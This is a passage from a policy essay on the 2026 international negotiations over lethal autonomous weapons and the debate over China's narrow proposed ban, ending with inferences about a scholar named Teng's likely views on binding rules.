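The main objection to a treaty is that it binds only the countries that join. Japan, an American ally, said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. But it preferred effective rules to binding ones and wanted all the countries with advanced technology to take part. If its neighbours stayed out, a treaty would restrain Japan but not them. This objection is weaker if a treaty also influences countries outside it. A widely accepted ban might make a weapon politically damaging for them too, though this is less likely if the weapon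 gives a large advantage.

### The negotiations of 2026

From 2 to 6 March, the GGE discussed a draft of the elements (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), and it met again at the start of September. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text. The text describes LAWS and calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and protection against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It also affirms that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

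The Red Cross pointed out that the group had not agreed on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly confirmed general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

On 29 October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The committee decides by majority, so nobody could veto the resolution, but it does not oblige the CCW to do anything. China's abstention is consistent with its papers, which support a narrow ban and insist on consensus. China may also have wanted to avoid both blame for opposing negotiations and pressure to join them soon.

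The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became one for a "framework protocol", and later for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the mandate was to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions.

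Løvold favours a treaty. The last talks took place behind closed doors, and the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weaker result to opposition from major arms producers such as Russia and the United States. Løvold does not mention China among the states that resisted.

The outcome is still a small advance, because the GGE now has to write the instrument itself and not only its elements. It will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, recommending whether the result should be a binding protocol. But it must again agree on that report by consensus. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to another procedure if consensus failed, a formal proposal under the convention's articles. Article 8 allows a majority of at least eighteen member states to call a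 conference on a new protocol. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines.

### The charge of ambiguity and the Chinese reply

Kania argued in 2018 that China's definition was so narrow that a ban based on it could be merely symbolic and would implicitly legitimise every other autonomous weapon. On the day China announced its support for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The PLA's 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania suggested that China might want to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion, while keeping its own options open.

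The contest did not contradict the proposal, which allowed development. The more serious problem is that a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would require China to give up almost nothing. An army has little use for a machine that it can't stop, that kills regardless of the target and changes in ways nobody expects, because such a machine would endanger its own soldiers. The laws of war also already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* also interpreted the five characteristics as "a package", so a weapon lacking any one of them would fall outside the ban.

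"Ambiguity" describes China's position in 2018 better than its position in 2022, when it openly stated that broad restrictions could harm national defence. A narrow definition also does not prove that the PLA plans to let machines fight alone. Kania thought this unlikely because PLA commanders value central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom.

Chinese scholars make a similar accusation against the West. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, argued that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" (non-binding standards) to build their own advantage. Geopolitechs likewise writes that Washington prefers "small-circle" rules among allies, which would protect its technological lead and keep China out of the drafting. The argument has some force, because a state that writes a voluntary code can fit it to weapons it already has and revise it later. But it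 does not answer Kania's objection, because a Western attempt to protect a lead would not make China's ban any broader, and China itself recommended ethical norms in 2022.

### Teng on binding rules and development

Teng is not known to have commented on any of these proposals, so his views on them must be inferred. The best evidence on whether he would want binding rules is his complaint in 2006 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came too late. Applied to autonomous weapons, this reasoning would favor prompt negotiations, as Austria and Belgium want, over waiting until conditions are "ripe". But he also studied voluntary steps, and he might judge differently in a field where China has more to give up than it had in space.

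It is even less clear from his words whether he wanted to restrict use or development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may acquire nuclear weapons, not their use, so his complaint suggests that he cared about possession. However, the space agreement that China and Russia proposed in 2002 would have banned placing weapons in orbit but not developing them on the ground. If Teng had that proposal in mind, he was willing to accept a limit that did not restrict development.
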